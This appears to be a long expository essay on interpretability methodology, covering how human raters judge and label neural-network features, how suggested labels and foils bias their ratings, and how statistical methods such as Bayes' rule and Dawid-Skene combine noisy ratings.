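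The network can represent a pattern even when a latent has a gap like this. The Arabic latent did not activate on several instances of the prefix "al-", but another latent that responds to Arabic activated on exactly those instances. The network represented the pattern, and the SAE had split it between latents. A rater who saw only the first latent's page would label it too broadly.

Finding a similar latent in a second network is weaker evidence than it seems. Bricken and colleagues trained a second network from a different random start and found a latent in it that had a correlation of 0.91 with the Arabic latent. But both networks learned from the same dataset, so a pattern in the text could have produced both latents, just as it can lead two raters to the same label.

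### Evidence from changing the unit

None of those tests shows whether the network uses the unit. Researchers can test this by changing the unit's activation and observing the effect on the output. An SAE learns only from the activations at its own layer, not from what later parts of the network do with them. So if changing a latent affects the output as expected from its label, the match is unlikely to be just a by-product of how the SAE grouped the inputs.

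Bricken and colleagues did this with the Arabic latent. Switching it off made the network worse at predicting Arabic characters. They also gave the network the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the latent at its highest observed activation. The network then produced text that matched the label instead of continuing the count. A "Stark" latent in a random network would fail this kind of test, because the later layers have not learned to use it.

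However, an intervention has to test the particular label. Korznikov and colleagues used a standard editing test, which measures whether an intervention can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language. The SAE with the limited decoder scored 0.73 and the fully trained one 0.72. But the test is trained to select which of the SAE's 73,728 latents to alter, so it can succeed by combining many latents whose individual labels are wrong. A stricter test is to change one latent and check for the specific effect its label implies.

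Interventions can also miss a unit that the network uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which two units, A and B, both copy an input that is either 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off A never changes the output, because B still carries the same information, so someone who tried only that would conclude that A does nothing. But setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output from 0 to 1. In a large network, finding the intervention that reveals a unit's role can be much harder, because backup routes like the one through B may operate only in some contexts.

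## What does seeing a proposed label do to a rating?

People often adopt a label they are shown, even one they would not have thought of themselves. The best evidence comes from text annotation, where a language model's suggestions made annotators agree much more with the model and with each other. Something similar probably happens when people rate network features, because language models now write many of the labels and the person often only checks them. Dalvi and colleagues' annotators began each round with the labels from earlier rounds, and the two researchers who rated SAE latents for *From Input to Output* judged interpretations that an agent had already written. None of the feature studies described so far randomly assigned raters to work with or without a label, so they can't show how much a label changes a rating.

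### How a label can change a judgment

A label can act as an anchor, a starting point that pulls the final answer towards itself. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The experimenters spun a wheel of fortune to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, then gave their estimate. The median estimate of this percentage was 25 in the group given 10 and 45 in the group given 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

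People also anchor on their own first steps. Students given five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 had a median answer of 2,250, while students given the same numbers in the opposite order had a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. A feature rater whose first snippet is about sport may similarly anchor on sport. Hiding the label therefore keeps raters from all sharing the same anchor, especially if each person sees the examples in a different order, but it doesn't prevent anchoring.

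Those experiments used numbers, and a label in words may work differently. A study by Chapman and Chapman, also described by Tversky and Kahneman, is a closer comparison. Participants saw the diagnoses of several invented mental patients, each with a drawing by that patient. They later greatly overestimated how often suspicious patients had drawn peculiar eyes, even when suspiciousness and peculiar eyes were negatively correlated. A rater who has read the label "deception" might likewise remember the snippets about lying and forget the rest.

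Raters may also look only for examples that confirm the label. In a task devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, people learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule, and they propose other sets of three to find the rule. Many guess "increasing by 2" and try sets such as 6, 8, 10. They are told that every set fits, because the actual rule is "increasing numbers", so they grow confident in a guess that is too narrow.

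Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, call this habit the positive test strategy and argue that it is often sensible. Suppose a latent is active on 1% of passages, and a label also fits 1%, but not exactly the same ones. By their formula, a passage that fits the label is 99 times as likely to expose an error as one that doesn't. Checking passages that fit is therefore a good way to test a label, as long as the rater can find out whether the latent is active on them.

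Finally, some people agree by default. *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* notes that survey respondents may do this when they are uncertain or have never considered the question. If "yes" endorses a false belief, the survey will overestimate how many people hold it. Of 28 studies that asked about conspiracy theories or other false claims, 27 used agree–disagree, yes–no or true–false questions.

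A rater who can't tell whether a label fits may also say yes when asked "Does this label fit?" In *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) cite more than five decades of research on this bias toward agreeing as a possible reason to ask about the specific item instead. For features, that could mean asking "How many of these ten examples fit the label?" or "Which of these four labels fits best?"

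### Why checking the top examples favours broad labels

In the ten invented snippets about sport and soup, every highlighted token is a plural noun, such as "metres", "kilos" or "points", so the label "plural nouns" fits all ten. "Units of measurement" arguably doesn't fit "points", and "numbers in sports reports" doesn't fit the litres of water. A rater who checked the three labels against the snippets would prefer "plural nouns", even though the invented latent responds only to nouns straight after a number, so it doesn't respond to most plural nouns in ordinary text.

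Klayman and Ha's analysis explains why. The unit is active on all the top-activating examples, so checking a label against them can reveal misses (inputs that activate the unit but don't fit the label) but not false positives (inputs that fit the label but don't activate the unit). A label broad enough to cover everything that activates the unit will always pass. Someone whose label is too broad needs to try new inputs that fit it, whereas Wason's participants, whose guess was too narrow, needed to try numbers that did not fit theirs.

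Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, criticize earlier human studies of image-network neurons. Those studies showed people the images that most strongly activated a neuron, along with a description, and asked how well the two matched. This measures recall, the share of active inputs that fit the label, but only for the strongest activations. It does not measure precision, the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the neuron.

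Their alternative is the correlation between the label and the activation across all inputs. If both are yes-or-no, this is

r = (P(active and fits) − P(active)P(fits)) / √(P(active)P(silent)P(fits)P(does not fit))

Suppose a latent is active on 1% of tokens. A broad label fits all of those tokens and another 4% of all tokens. A narrower label misses a tenth of the active tokens, but nearly all the tokens it fits are active.

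| Label | Recall | Precision | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 100% | 20% | 0.44 |
| Narrower | 90% | 90% | 0.90 |

A test on active examples alone would rank the broad label first, and the correlation ranks it a distant second.

Using people to measure this correlation is expensive. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that having three raters check one label against every image in their dataset would cost about $600. They cut the number of images about thirtyfold by choosing mostly images that strongly activate the neuron and that a cheap image model rates as likely to fit the label. Raters only have to say whether a picture contains, for example, a lizard. They don't need to decide what the neuron represents, so an attractive label has less chance to influence their answers.

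*From Input to Output* tests the labels of SAE latents without human raters. A language model writes some prompts that the label covers and some similar prompts that it excludes. The label passes if the latent is active on at least 80% of the covered prompts and inactive on at least 80% of the excluded ones. A label that is too broad should fail on the covered prompts, and one that is too narrow should fail on the excluded ones. However, the test can miss a label that is too broad if the model writes only typical examples. For instance, if a latent is active only on plural nouns that follow a number, the label "plural nouns" might still pass because most of the model's examples happened to include a number.

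### Rating labels alongside foils

A foil label is a plausible label taken from a different feature, used to test whether raters will accept any label they see. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, August 2026) used foils to study Steerling-8B, a language model that learns to pass its predictions through a library of more than 33,000 named concepts. To build the library, another language model tagged millions of passages, the researchers clustered the tags, and a language model named each cluster. The researchers worried that the naming model might have given fluent names to meaningless clusters, and that a second language model would accept those names.

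The human raters saw a list of words for each concept, ranked by

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

This is how common the word w is in passages about concept c, compared with how common it is in all passages. The lists came from tagged text, not from the network's activations, so the study shows how people label word lists but not how they interpret latents or neurons.

In phase 1, nine people gave 303 responses on 100 concepts without seeing any proposed label. They named each list and scored how clearly it formed a recognisable concept, from 1 to 5. The average score was 3.52. About 55% of the scores were 4 or 5, and 17% were 1 or 2.

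Agreement on these scores was moderate, with an intraclass correlation of 0.43, so less than half of the variation came from differences between the lists. The raters were unanimous on whether the list was coherent for 53% of the concepts. If a score of 4 or more counts as coherent, three people answering at random would have been unanimous about 26% of the time.

In phase 2, eight people rated labels for 34 of the concepts, again from 1 to 5. For each word list they scored the system's label, two labels that other people had written in phase 1, and two foils. The taxonomy foil was the label of a nearby concept in a library classification of subjects, and the embedding foil was a similarly worded label from a different concept. A deliberately generic filler replaced the second human label in the eight cases where it was missing. The labels appeared in random order without their sources, and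 nobody rated a label they had written.

| Label | Average score | Standard deviation | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's | 3.98 | 1.04 | 205 |
| Another person's | 3.50 | 1.17 | 402 |
| Embedding foil | 2.72 | 1.30 | 205 |
| Taxonomy foil | 2.08 | 1.11 | 205 |
| Generic filler | 1.62 | 1.06 | 8 |

These raters did not accept every label. But the embedding foil scored only 0.78 below labels that people had written for the actual list, and judging from its standard deviation, perhaps a quarter of its ratings were 4 or 5. Some of those high ratings may be fair, since a foil with similar wording may partly fit the list. The result also depends on the choice of foil, and the raters would have looked more discerning if Madsen and colleagues had used only taxonomy foils.

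The system's label had a 62% chance of outscoring a human one (95% interval 58% to 66%). It may have scored higher without describing the concept better, because raters compared labels with the words most typical of the concept, and a label that is too broad does well on that test. The contest was also uneven, because the language model was given 50 to 100 of the original tags, while each human label came from one person who saw only the word list.

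Fluent wording alone probably doesn't explain the system's advantage. The advantage was only 0.22 points for the least coherent word lists, compared with 0.54 for the middle group and 0.52 for the most coherent. If raters had been responding only to style, it should have been at least as large for the least coherent lists, where they had less else to go on.

Phase 2 can't show whether seeing a label changed how people read the words, because everyone saw labels and nobody scored the lists for coherence again. People may also be more critical of a label when they compare several side by side than when they see only one, as feature raters usually do.

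### What suggestions do in text annotation

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) compared annotators with and without suggestions in a preregistered experiment on 410 crowdworkers. The main task was to tag 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination, using any of 20 tags. Some annotators saw no suggestions. Others saw tags from the language model GPT-4, either as text, as text labelled as AI-generated, or already highlighted on the answer form. Five people tagged each excerpt in each condition.

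| People who chose a tag that GPT-4 suggested | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of presenting the suggestions. Unanimity was highest, at 38%, when the tags were already highlighted, so the form's design also affected agreement.

The annotators were still paying attention. They failed 11.6% of the check questions overall, and the rate did not differ significantly between conditions. Those who saw suggestions felt more confident, but they took 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 for people working unaided. Some of that time went on an extra question about the quality of the suggestions.

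The suggestions would also have changed the conclusions of anyone studying why these New Yorkers got vaccinated. "Basing decisions on data" was the least common personal motive in the unaided annotations, with 4 occurrences, but it appeared 19 times when annotators saw GPT-4's tags as text.

GPT-4's average F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the answer key was the assisted annotations instead of the unaided ones. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed and wrongly added tags. For one tag about health education, the score rose from 0.20 to 0.76. We can't tell from these scores whether the assisted annotations were worse, because the tags are partly a matter of opinion. But GPT-4 agreed more with another language model, Llama 3.1 70B (0.62), than either model did with unaided people (0.47 and 0.44). The models may have shared an interpretation of the tags that people adopted only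 after seeing it.

A feature study could easily make the same mistake. If people check a language model's labels and researchers then use the approved labels to measure how well that model interprets features, the score will partly reflect how much its labels influenced the people who checked them.

The effect also appeared among experts in a smaller study. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to assign topics to the paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert worked on one interview with a model's suggestions and another without. Each of the four interviews was done both ways, by different experts. On average, experts working alone chose 44% of the topics that the model had assigned, while those who saw its suggestions chose 71%.

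The increase varied greatly between interviews. For one, the figure rose from 31% to 85%, and for another only from 68% to 71%. Each interview had only one expert per condition, so some of these differences may come from the experts rather than the suggestions.

An earlier stage of the study is closer to naming features, because the experts had to come up with the topics themselves. The pair who saw the model's list, which included many broad topics, mostly grouped or removed its suggestions and ended with 12 topics. The pair who worked without the list ended with 27, many of them more specific. Each expert read a different interview, so differences between the interviews could explain some of the gap. But all four experts agreed on a final list of 20 topics, and five of those were completely absent from the model's list. One of the five, civil society advocacy, accounted for 16.4% of the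 topic coverage in that stage's documents.

*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025), a study of sentiment, found a much smaller effect on agreement. Two people checked a model's labels for 40 pieces of Polish text, deciding whether each of 24 emotions and other qualities applied. They agreed with each other, and with the model, 70% to 80% of the time. When the researchers hid the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so they went back to showing the labels.

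That comparison may understate the effect because the annotators did the blind task second, after they had seen how the model used all 24 labels. They had no written definitions, so they may have learned what the labels meant from the model's answers. In later results, positive agreement between the model and the two annotators was 0.82 and 0.80, slightly higher than the 0.79 between the annotators. We would expect this if both annotators had moved towards the model's answers, but also if those answers were typical.

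### How a shared label raises agreement without raising accuracy

Suppose two raters give the same yes-or-no answer 60% of the time when they work alone. If their errors are independent and they are equally accurate, each must be right about 72% of the time, because 0.72² + 0.28² is about 0.60.

Now suppose that both see a suggested answer, and each independently adopts it half the time. They both adopt it in a quarter of cases and always agree in those. In half the cases, one adopts it and the other answers alone, and they agree whenever the unaided answer matches the suggestion. In the remaining quarter, they both answer alone and agree 60% of the time. In general,

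new agreement = s² + 2s(1 − s)q + (1 − s)²A

where s is the chance that a rater adopts the suggestion, q is the chance that an unaided answer matches it, and A is the agreement without it. If the suggestion is exactly as accurate as the raters and its errors are independent of theirs, q is also 60%. Agreement then rises to 0.25 + 0.30 + 0.15 = 70%, while accuracy stays at 72%.

| Suggestion | Agreement between raters | Accuracy of each rater |
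|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 72% |
| Right 50% of the time | 65% | 61% |
| Right 72% of the time | 70% | 72% |
| Right 90% of the time | 74% | 81% |

Agreement rises even when the suggestion is no better than a coin toss and makes the raters less accurate. In this example, it rises as long as the suggestion is right more than about 28% of the time. Kappa doesn't correct for the effect of a shared suggestion, because it subtracts only the agreement expected from independent guessing. If yes and no answers are equally common, the increase in agreement from 60% to 70% doubles kappa from 0.20 to 0.40.

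Schroeder and colleagues warn that when annotators see the same suggestions, researchers can treat higher agreement as a sign of quality only if they have reason to think the suggestions are better than people's own judgments. For features, researchers can often check this by testing the suggested label's predictions against the network.

### A test with no label, the system's label or a foil

An experiment on latents could use three versions of each latent's page, with the same examples but either no label, the system's label or a foil. The researcher would randomly assign the versions to raters, so that each latent appears in all three versions but no rater sees the same latent twice.

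Every rater would score how clear the pattern is, write a label, and predict whether the latent is active on some new inputs. These should include several inputs that fit the system's label but don't activate the latent, and several that fit the foil but not the system's label. The predictions can be checked against the latent's actual activations, so the study could show whether seeing a label made raters more accurate or only made them agree more.

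The results could also help separate the reasons why labels influence people:

- If raters anchor on the label, those who see a foil should write labels that resemble it.
- If they look only for confirmation, they should accept broad labels too readily and wrongly predict activity on inputs that fit them.
- If they agree by default, they should say yes more often to every label, and the effect should shrink when they have to choose between labels instead.

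Some pages should be control sets of random examples, again with and without labels. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' BERT study, about a third of single judgments on random sentences reported a pattern that wasn't there, and a plausible label might well raise that rate. If it rose from 33% to 53%, a study with about 90 control judgments in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a rise to 43% would take about 370 per group, or more if each person judged many pages.

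The foils should be plausible enough that a rater might accept them. Raters would easily reject a label about cooking for a latent that responds to computer code, so a better foil would be the label of another latent that is active on similar code. Foils should also be rare enough that raters don't expect them. People in Müller and Hartmann's experiment reported more faces and houses in pure noise when they expected more images to contain one. Raters who knew that half the labels were wrong would probably be more sceptical than they are in ordinary work, where most labels look reasonable.

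### When it makes sense to show labels

The strongest practical argument for showing labels is speed, although the evidence for it is mixed. Choi and colleagues' experts got through 225 words a minute with suggestions and 96 without, but Schroeder and colleagues' crowdworkers saved no time. Geva and colleagues' raters needed 8.5 minutes per word list, a rate at which 100 lists would take one person about 14 hours. If labels halved that time, the same budget would pay for twice as many ratings. But extra ratings reduce only the errors that differ between raters, so they wouldn't correct a mistake that everyone had copied from the label.

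Labels also give raters a shared vocabulary. This makes their answers easier to compare, but it makes raters less likely to report a pattern that no label describes.

The case for showing a label is strongest when the rater doesn't know enough to think of it but can check it. Someone who doesn't recognise the drug names in a latent's passages may see no pattern, but the label "retinoids" gives them something to look up. Such labels may be right far more often than unaided guesses, in which case adopting them improves accuracy as well as agreement. A label such as "abstract relationships" gives the rater much less to check, so they can do little except trust it or ignore it.

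A study can get some of these benefits and still measure independent agreement if raters write their own label and score before they see the system's, and can then revise their answers. The researcher keeps both versions, using the first to measure how far people agree unaided and the revisions to measure how much the label influenced them. This loses most of the time saved by showing the label from the start, so a large project might use this method for a random tenth of its latents and show the label immediately for the rest.

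## How can noisy or over-eager raters be combined into a usable judgment?

Several unreliable raters can give a reliable answer together if they make different mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel out. If they all make the same mistake, adding raters only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Any method of combining ratings therefore depends on an assumption about how the raters' errors are related, and the simplest methods assume they are unrelated.

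### Nine crowdworkers per photograph

*Beyond Top Activations* (2026) includes a test of crowdworkers' accuracy. It is the revised version of the study in which Oikarinen and colleagues scored labels by their correlation with a neuron's activation across all images. The researchers labelled ten neurons from ResNet-50, an image network, each with a category from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw a label and 15 photographs at a time and selected the photographs that contained the thing named. Nine people judged each of 600 photographs per neuron, and the researchers checked their answers against ImageNet's own categories.

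The workers were wrong about 23% of the time, even though the researchers had favoured categories that seemed unambiguous. In the 2025 version, which tested five neurons with very clear labels such as "lizard", the error rate was 13%. Some of these errors come from mistakes in ImageNet's categories, which served as the answer key. The workers also moved fast, spending about 15 seconds on each page of 15 photographs, which paid $0.05. Three of the researchers agreed more closely when they did the same task on a smaller set, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.774, compared with 0.395 for the crowdworkers.

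An error rate of 23% makes estimates for rare concepts very inaccurate. Suppose 10 of 1,000 photographs contain a lizard. One worker will select about 8 of those 10 and about 228 of the other 990, so only 3% of the selected photographs will contain a lizard. A majority vote of three workers lowers the error rate to 13%, but still wrongly selects about 133 photographs. Even a vote of nine would produce about 35 wrong selections alongside the 10 right ones.

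### Averages, votes and Bayes' rule

The trouble with a vote is that it treats "lizard" and "no lizard" as equally likely before anyone looks. Bayes' rule starts instead from how common the concept is. If a of m raters say yes, then

P(present) = β(1 − η)ᵃηᵐ⁻ᵃ / [β(1 − η)ᵃηᵐ⁻ᵃ + (1 − β)ηᵃ(1 − η)ᵐ⁻ᵃ]

Here β is the prior, the probability that the concept is present before anyone rates the photograph, and η is the raters' error rate. The calculation is easier with odds. The 2025 version used a prior of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and an error rate of 13%. A yes is 0.87/0.13, or 6.7, times as likely when the concept is present as when it is absent, so each yes multiplies the odds by 6.7 and each no divides them by the same number. The 2026 version used a prior of 5% and an error rate of 23%, so each yes multiplies the odds by only 3.3.

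| Unanimous yes from | 1% prior, 13% error | 5% prior, 23% error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 rater | 6% | 15% |
| 2 raters | 31% | 37% |
| 3 raters | 75% | 66% |

With two yes answers and one no, the no cancels one yes, and the 2026 settings give a 15% probability that the concept is present. A majority vote would count the concept as present, and an average would give 0.67.

To see what this does to a label's score, suppose a label is perfect, so that its true correlation with the neuron is 1, and the concept appears in 1% of photographs. If raters judge every photograph and err independently 23% of the time, the measured correlation will be far too low whichever rule the researchers use:

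| Ratings per photograph | Measured correlation |
|---|---|
| One rater | 0.13 |
| Three raters, majority vote | 0.21 |
| Three raters, average | 0.22 |
| Three raters, Bayes' rule with a 5% prior | 0.35 |

The prior in the last row is five times too high, but using the correct prior would raise the result only to 0.36. This fits the researchers' finding that any prior between 2% and 20% worked well on their crowdworker data.

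The researchers also tried a different prior for each photograph, taken from SigLIP, a model that estimates how well text matches an image. This gave the smallest errors in their tests, but the prior can outweigh the raters' answers. In the 2025 version it could be as low as 0.1%, in which case three unanimous crowdworkers could raise the probability to only about 23%.

The SigLIP prior also affected one of the study's main comparisons. The best labels came from Linear Explanations, a method that learns its labels from SigLIP's judgments. On an image transformer, when the prior was the same for every photograph, these labels had an average correlation of 0.102, against 0.093 for those from CLIP-Dissect, a rival method. Chance could easily explain that difference. With SigLIP's priors, the figures were 0.245 and 0.157, and the difference was significant. Linear Explanations scored higher in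 both cases, but most of its lead in the second came from using priors from the same model that its labels were learned from.

### How many raters per photograph?

Each rating cost $0.004, so the researchers' budget of about $2.20 per label could buy one rating each for 540 photographs or three each for 180. Using more photographs reduces sampling uncertainty, while collecting more ratings per photograph reduces the noise in each answer. Fewer raters per photograph worked better on small budgets, and more raters worked better on large ones. For this budget, three was among the best choices with either kind of prior, and *Beyond Top Activations* estimated that the measured correlations would be off by about 25% with the uniform prior and 20% with SigLIP's.

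The 2025 version used two raters and 90 photographs, at $0.72 per label. Two raters were best at most budgets with the uniform prior. One was usually best with SigLIP's prior, but at this budget a second rater made almost no difference to the error. The expected errors were only 16% and 12%, lower than in the revision, even though the revision's labels cost three times as much each. The revision's higher estimate of rater error is probably the main reason.

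The main study covered 1,000 neuron-label pairs and cost $2,160, compared with an estimated $90,000 using uniformly sampled photographs and majority votes. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute about a thirteenfold saving to the choice of photographs, down from thirtyfold in the 2025 version, and about a threefold saving to Bayes' rule. The first saving depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. When it recognised the concept almost perfectly, using it to choose photographs reduced the average error for a sample of 180 from 68% to 9%. When it did little better than guessing, the error was 27% with or without it. SigLIP could easily do as poorly on medical or protein features.

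It can take many human ratings to match a model's accuracy. In the crowdworker test, people alone needed about 800 ratings per label to be as accurate as SigLIP alone, so the main study's 540 ratings would have been less accurate without SigLIP. Above about 1,000 ratings, people alone did best.

### Averaging scores, and the errors that survive it

Feature studies often ask for a score instead of a yes or no. If r is the reliability of one rater's scores, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of n raters:

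R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If one rater's reliability is 0.4, the average of five raters' scores has a reliability of about 0.77. The gains shrink quickly as raters are added, and reaching 0.9 would take 14 raters. When Madsen and colleagues had raters score word lists for coherence, one rater's reliability was 0.43, so an average of three similar raters would have a reliability of about 0.69.

Reliability here means how closely the average would match the average from another group of similar raters, but both groups could be wrong in the same way. Suppose that half of the agreement behind the 0.4 comes from how clear the features are, and half from a shared liking for familiar topics. In one person's scores, real clarity accounts for 20% of the variance, the shared liking for another 20%, and personal error for the remaining 60%. Averaging five people's scores cuts the personal error from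 60 to 12 but leaves the other two parts at 20 each, so real clarity makes up 20/52, or 38%, of the variance in the average. With unlimited raters, reliability would reach 1, but real clarity would make up only half of the variance.

Raters can make the same error because they have all seen the same proposed label, or because the material is difficult. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) describes a project on marking names in text, where annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names. As a result, they agreed on the wrong answer more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

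The crowdworkers' data also show signs of shared errors. If workers had erred independently, each at a rate of 23% whether or not the concept was present, kappa could not have exceeded (1 − 2 × 0.23)², or 0.29, but it was 0.395. Many workers may have made errors on the same photographs, or workers may have missed concepts much more often than they reported ones that were not there.

The researchers tested the second possibility by letting the error rate vary between photographs. In the beta distribution that best fitted the ratings (parameters 0.75 and 2.5), the average error rate is 23%, but about one photograph in eight has an error rate above 50%. For those photographs, a larger crowd would be more likely to give the wrong answer, at least by ImageNet's categories. Including this variation in the Bayes' rule calculation made the estimates slightly worse, perhaps because nine ratings are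 too few to work out each photograph's error rate.

Pattern-seeking bias partly averages out if people imagine patterns in different places. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' BERT study, requiring both annotators to report a pattern would have cut the false-alarm rate from 33% to 14%, while the share of neuron pages accepted would have fallen only from 84% to 80%. This requirement would not have helped if both annotators had mistaken the same coincidences for patterns.

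### Separate error rates for each rater

A lenient rater and a strict one make opposite mistakes, which a single error rate can't distinguish. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each rater's error rates without knowing the right answers. They wanted to combine patient histories taken by several doctors. For a yes-or-no question, their model estimates a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for each rater.

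An example from Passonneau and Carpenter, originally about two categories of word meaning, shows how much this can change the answer. Suppose 20% of features have a pattern, and three raters judge one of them:

| Rater | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | yes |
| B | 65% | 30% | yes |
| C | 90% | 20% | no |

If the pattern is present, these answers have a probability of 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10. If it is absent, the probability is 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80. Multiplying by the priors of 0.2 and 0.8 gives 0.00975 and 0.0768, so the probability that the pattern is present is 0.00975/(0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%. This is low even though the majority said yes, because A and B often say yes when there is no pattern and C rarely misses one.

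In practice the rates are unknown. The usual procedure starts with a provisional answer for each feature, such as the majority vote, and estimates each rater's rates as if those answers were correct. It then uses the rates to recalculate the probability of each answer, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. A rater who says yes 90% of the time whether or not there is a pattern ends up with no influence. A lenient rater who says yes less often when there is no pattern can still contribute a good deal, because a "no" from that person is strong evidence that the pattern is absent.

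Fitting the model takes at least three raters. Two raters' answers give only three independent numbers (how often both said yes, and how often each said yes alone), but the model has five unknowns (two rates per rater and the share of features with a pattern). Three raters give seven numbers for seven unknowns. Control sets lower the minimum to two raters, because they measure the false-alarm rates directly and leave three unknowns for the three numbers.

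The model can overfit when there are many possible answers. On a five-point scale, it must estimate 20 rates for each rater, and a small study has only about that many features. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) proposes variants to reduce this problem. GLAD, a simpler model, estimates one ability for each rater and one difficulty for each item. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends GLAD when some items are harder than others, but notes that it assumes symmetric errors. This makes GLAD a poor choice for over-eager raters, whose errors are mostly false alarms.

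All the rates are estimated from the raters' own answers, so shared errors remain a problem. The calculation multiplies the raters' probabilities, which is valid only if their errors are independent once the true answer is known, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains. If most raters see patterns in the same arbitrary sets, the model will classify those sets as having patterns and count the one careful rater's correct answers as misses.

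When errors are mostly independent, the approach can do well with cheap raters. Passonneau and Carpenter used it on crowdworkers' judgments of which dictionary sense a word had in a sentence, with up to 25 judgments per sentence. The data cost less than half as much as with the conventional method. For most sentences the model gave one sense a high probability, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, though a sense with high probability can still be wrong.

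### Correcting the share of interpretable features

Researchers who report only what fraction of features are interpretable don't need to know which ones they are. They can correct the observed fraction with the same formula that adjusts for false alarms on control sets, π = (y − f)/(h − f), where π is the true share, y the share raters accept, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate.

For the neuron pages in the BERT study, y was 0.84 and f was 0.33. If h was 0.95, then π is 0.51/0.62, or about 82%. The two kinds of error nearly cancel out, so the correction changes little, but the answer depends heavily on h:

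| Assumed hit rate | Corrected share with a pattern |
|---|---|
| 100% | 76% |
| 95% | 82% |
| 90% | 89% |
| 85% | 98% |
| 80% | 109%, which is impossible |

An error of one percentage point in the hit rate h shifts the result by π/(h − f) points, and the same error in the false-alarm rate f shifts it by (1 − π)/(h − f) points. At the 82% estimate, these shifts are 1.3 and 0.3 points, so the hit rate matters much more here. Control sets measure the false-alarm rate, but feature studies rarely measure the hit rate. The false-alarm rate matters much more for a dictionary in which few latents have a pattern.

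Agreement between the annotators can narrow the range for the hit rate, h. If h had been 85%, the two annotators should have disagreed on six or seven of the 25 neuron pages, because each would have independently missed some real patterns, but they disagreed on only two. The best fit to their answers is a hit rate close to 100%, which implies that about 76% of the pages had a pattern. This calculation also assumes independent errors. If the two colleagues overlooked the same kinds of pattern, it would overestimate their hit rate.

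Planted patterns would give a direct estimate of h, but they are likely to be more obvious than real ones, which would make the estimate too high and the corrected share too low.

The correction also magnifies sampling error, because it divides by h − f. With 25 pages, an observed 84% is uncertain by about 14 points either way. Dividing by 0.62 widens that to 23 points, even if h and f are known exactly, so the data are consistent with anything from about 59% to 100%.

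### When disagreement is worth keeping

All these methods treat the minority as mistaken, but some features have more than one correct label. One neuron in *Beyond Top Activations* activates for both trains and invertebrates. If six raters wrote "trains" and three wrote "insects", a vote would keep only "trains" and miss the neuron's response to invertebrates. Researchers can instead keep both labels and test each against the activations as a separate yes-or-no question.

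Keeping several labels can improve the description. Linear Explanations can describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. In an automated test on ResNet-50 neurons, one-concept descriptions had an average correlation of 0.24 with the activations, while descriptions averaging nearly five concepts reached 0.38.

Researchers should also test labels that differ in level of detail before merging them. If one rater writes "decimal numbers" and another writes "percentages", checking whether the latent responds to sums of money such as $4.50 will show which label is closer. Both may be right, since a latent could respond strongly to percentages and weakly to other decimals. In that case, it would be useful to record both labels and the part of the activation range each one fits.

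Inputs can be ambiguous. For example, raters may disagree about whether a toy lizard counts as a lizard. The crowdworkers' disagreements came partly from this kind of uncertainty and partly from unusable labels such as "Undetermined Selectivity". If nine raters split five to four in favour of the concept, Bayes' rule with the 2026 settings gives a 15% chance that it is present. When raters disagree because the photograph is ambiguous, the average of their votes, 0.56, is a better record of their judgments.

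The pattern of disagreement helps distinguish ambiguity from noise. If every photograph had a 23% error rate and workers erred independently, nine workers would split five to four on about 12% of photographs. Many more such splits would suggest that some photographs have no clear answer. When raters write labels, a split into two groups that each agree on their own theme suggests that the feature has two meanings, but if nine raters give unrelated themes, they are more likely to be imagining patterns. Asking people to rate some features again after a few weeks would also help, since a rater with a consistent interpretation should repeat it and one who guessed often won't.

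### When raters should talk to each other

Discussion helps most when one rater has evidence the others lack. Someone who recognises isotretinoin as a retinoid can show the others a theme they would accept once they looked it up. Discussion can also reveal that raters understood the question differently, for example if one thought a single exception ruled out a theme and another allowed three.

Having raters settle on one label together does harm when two labels are defensible. A junior rater may give way to a senior one, or the group may choose a label vague enough for everyone to accept. The published data then contain only the agreed label, so readers can't tell that the raters had seen two different things. For the same reason, Dalvi and colleagues' published agreement on BERT's word clusters can't show how far the annotators had differed.

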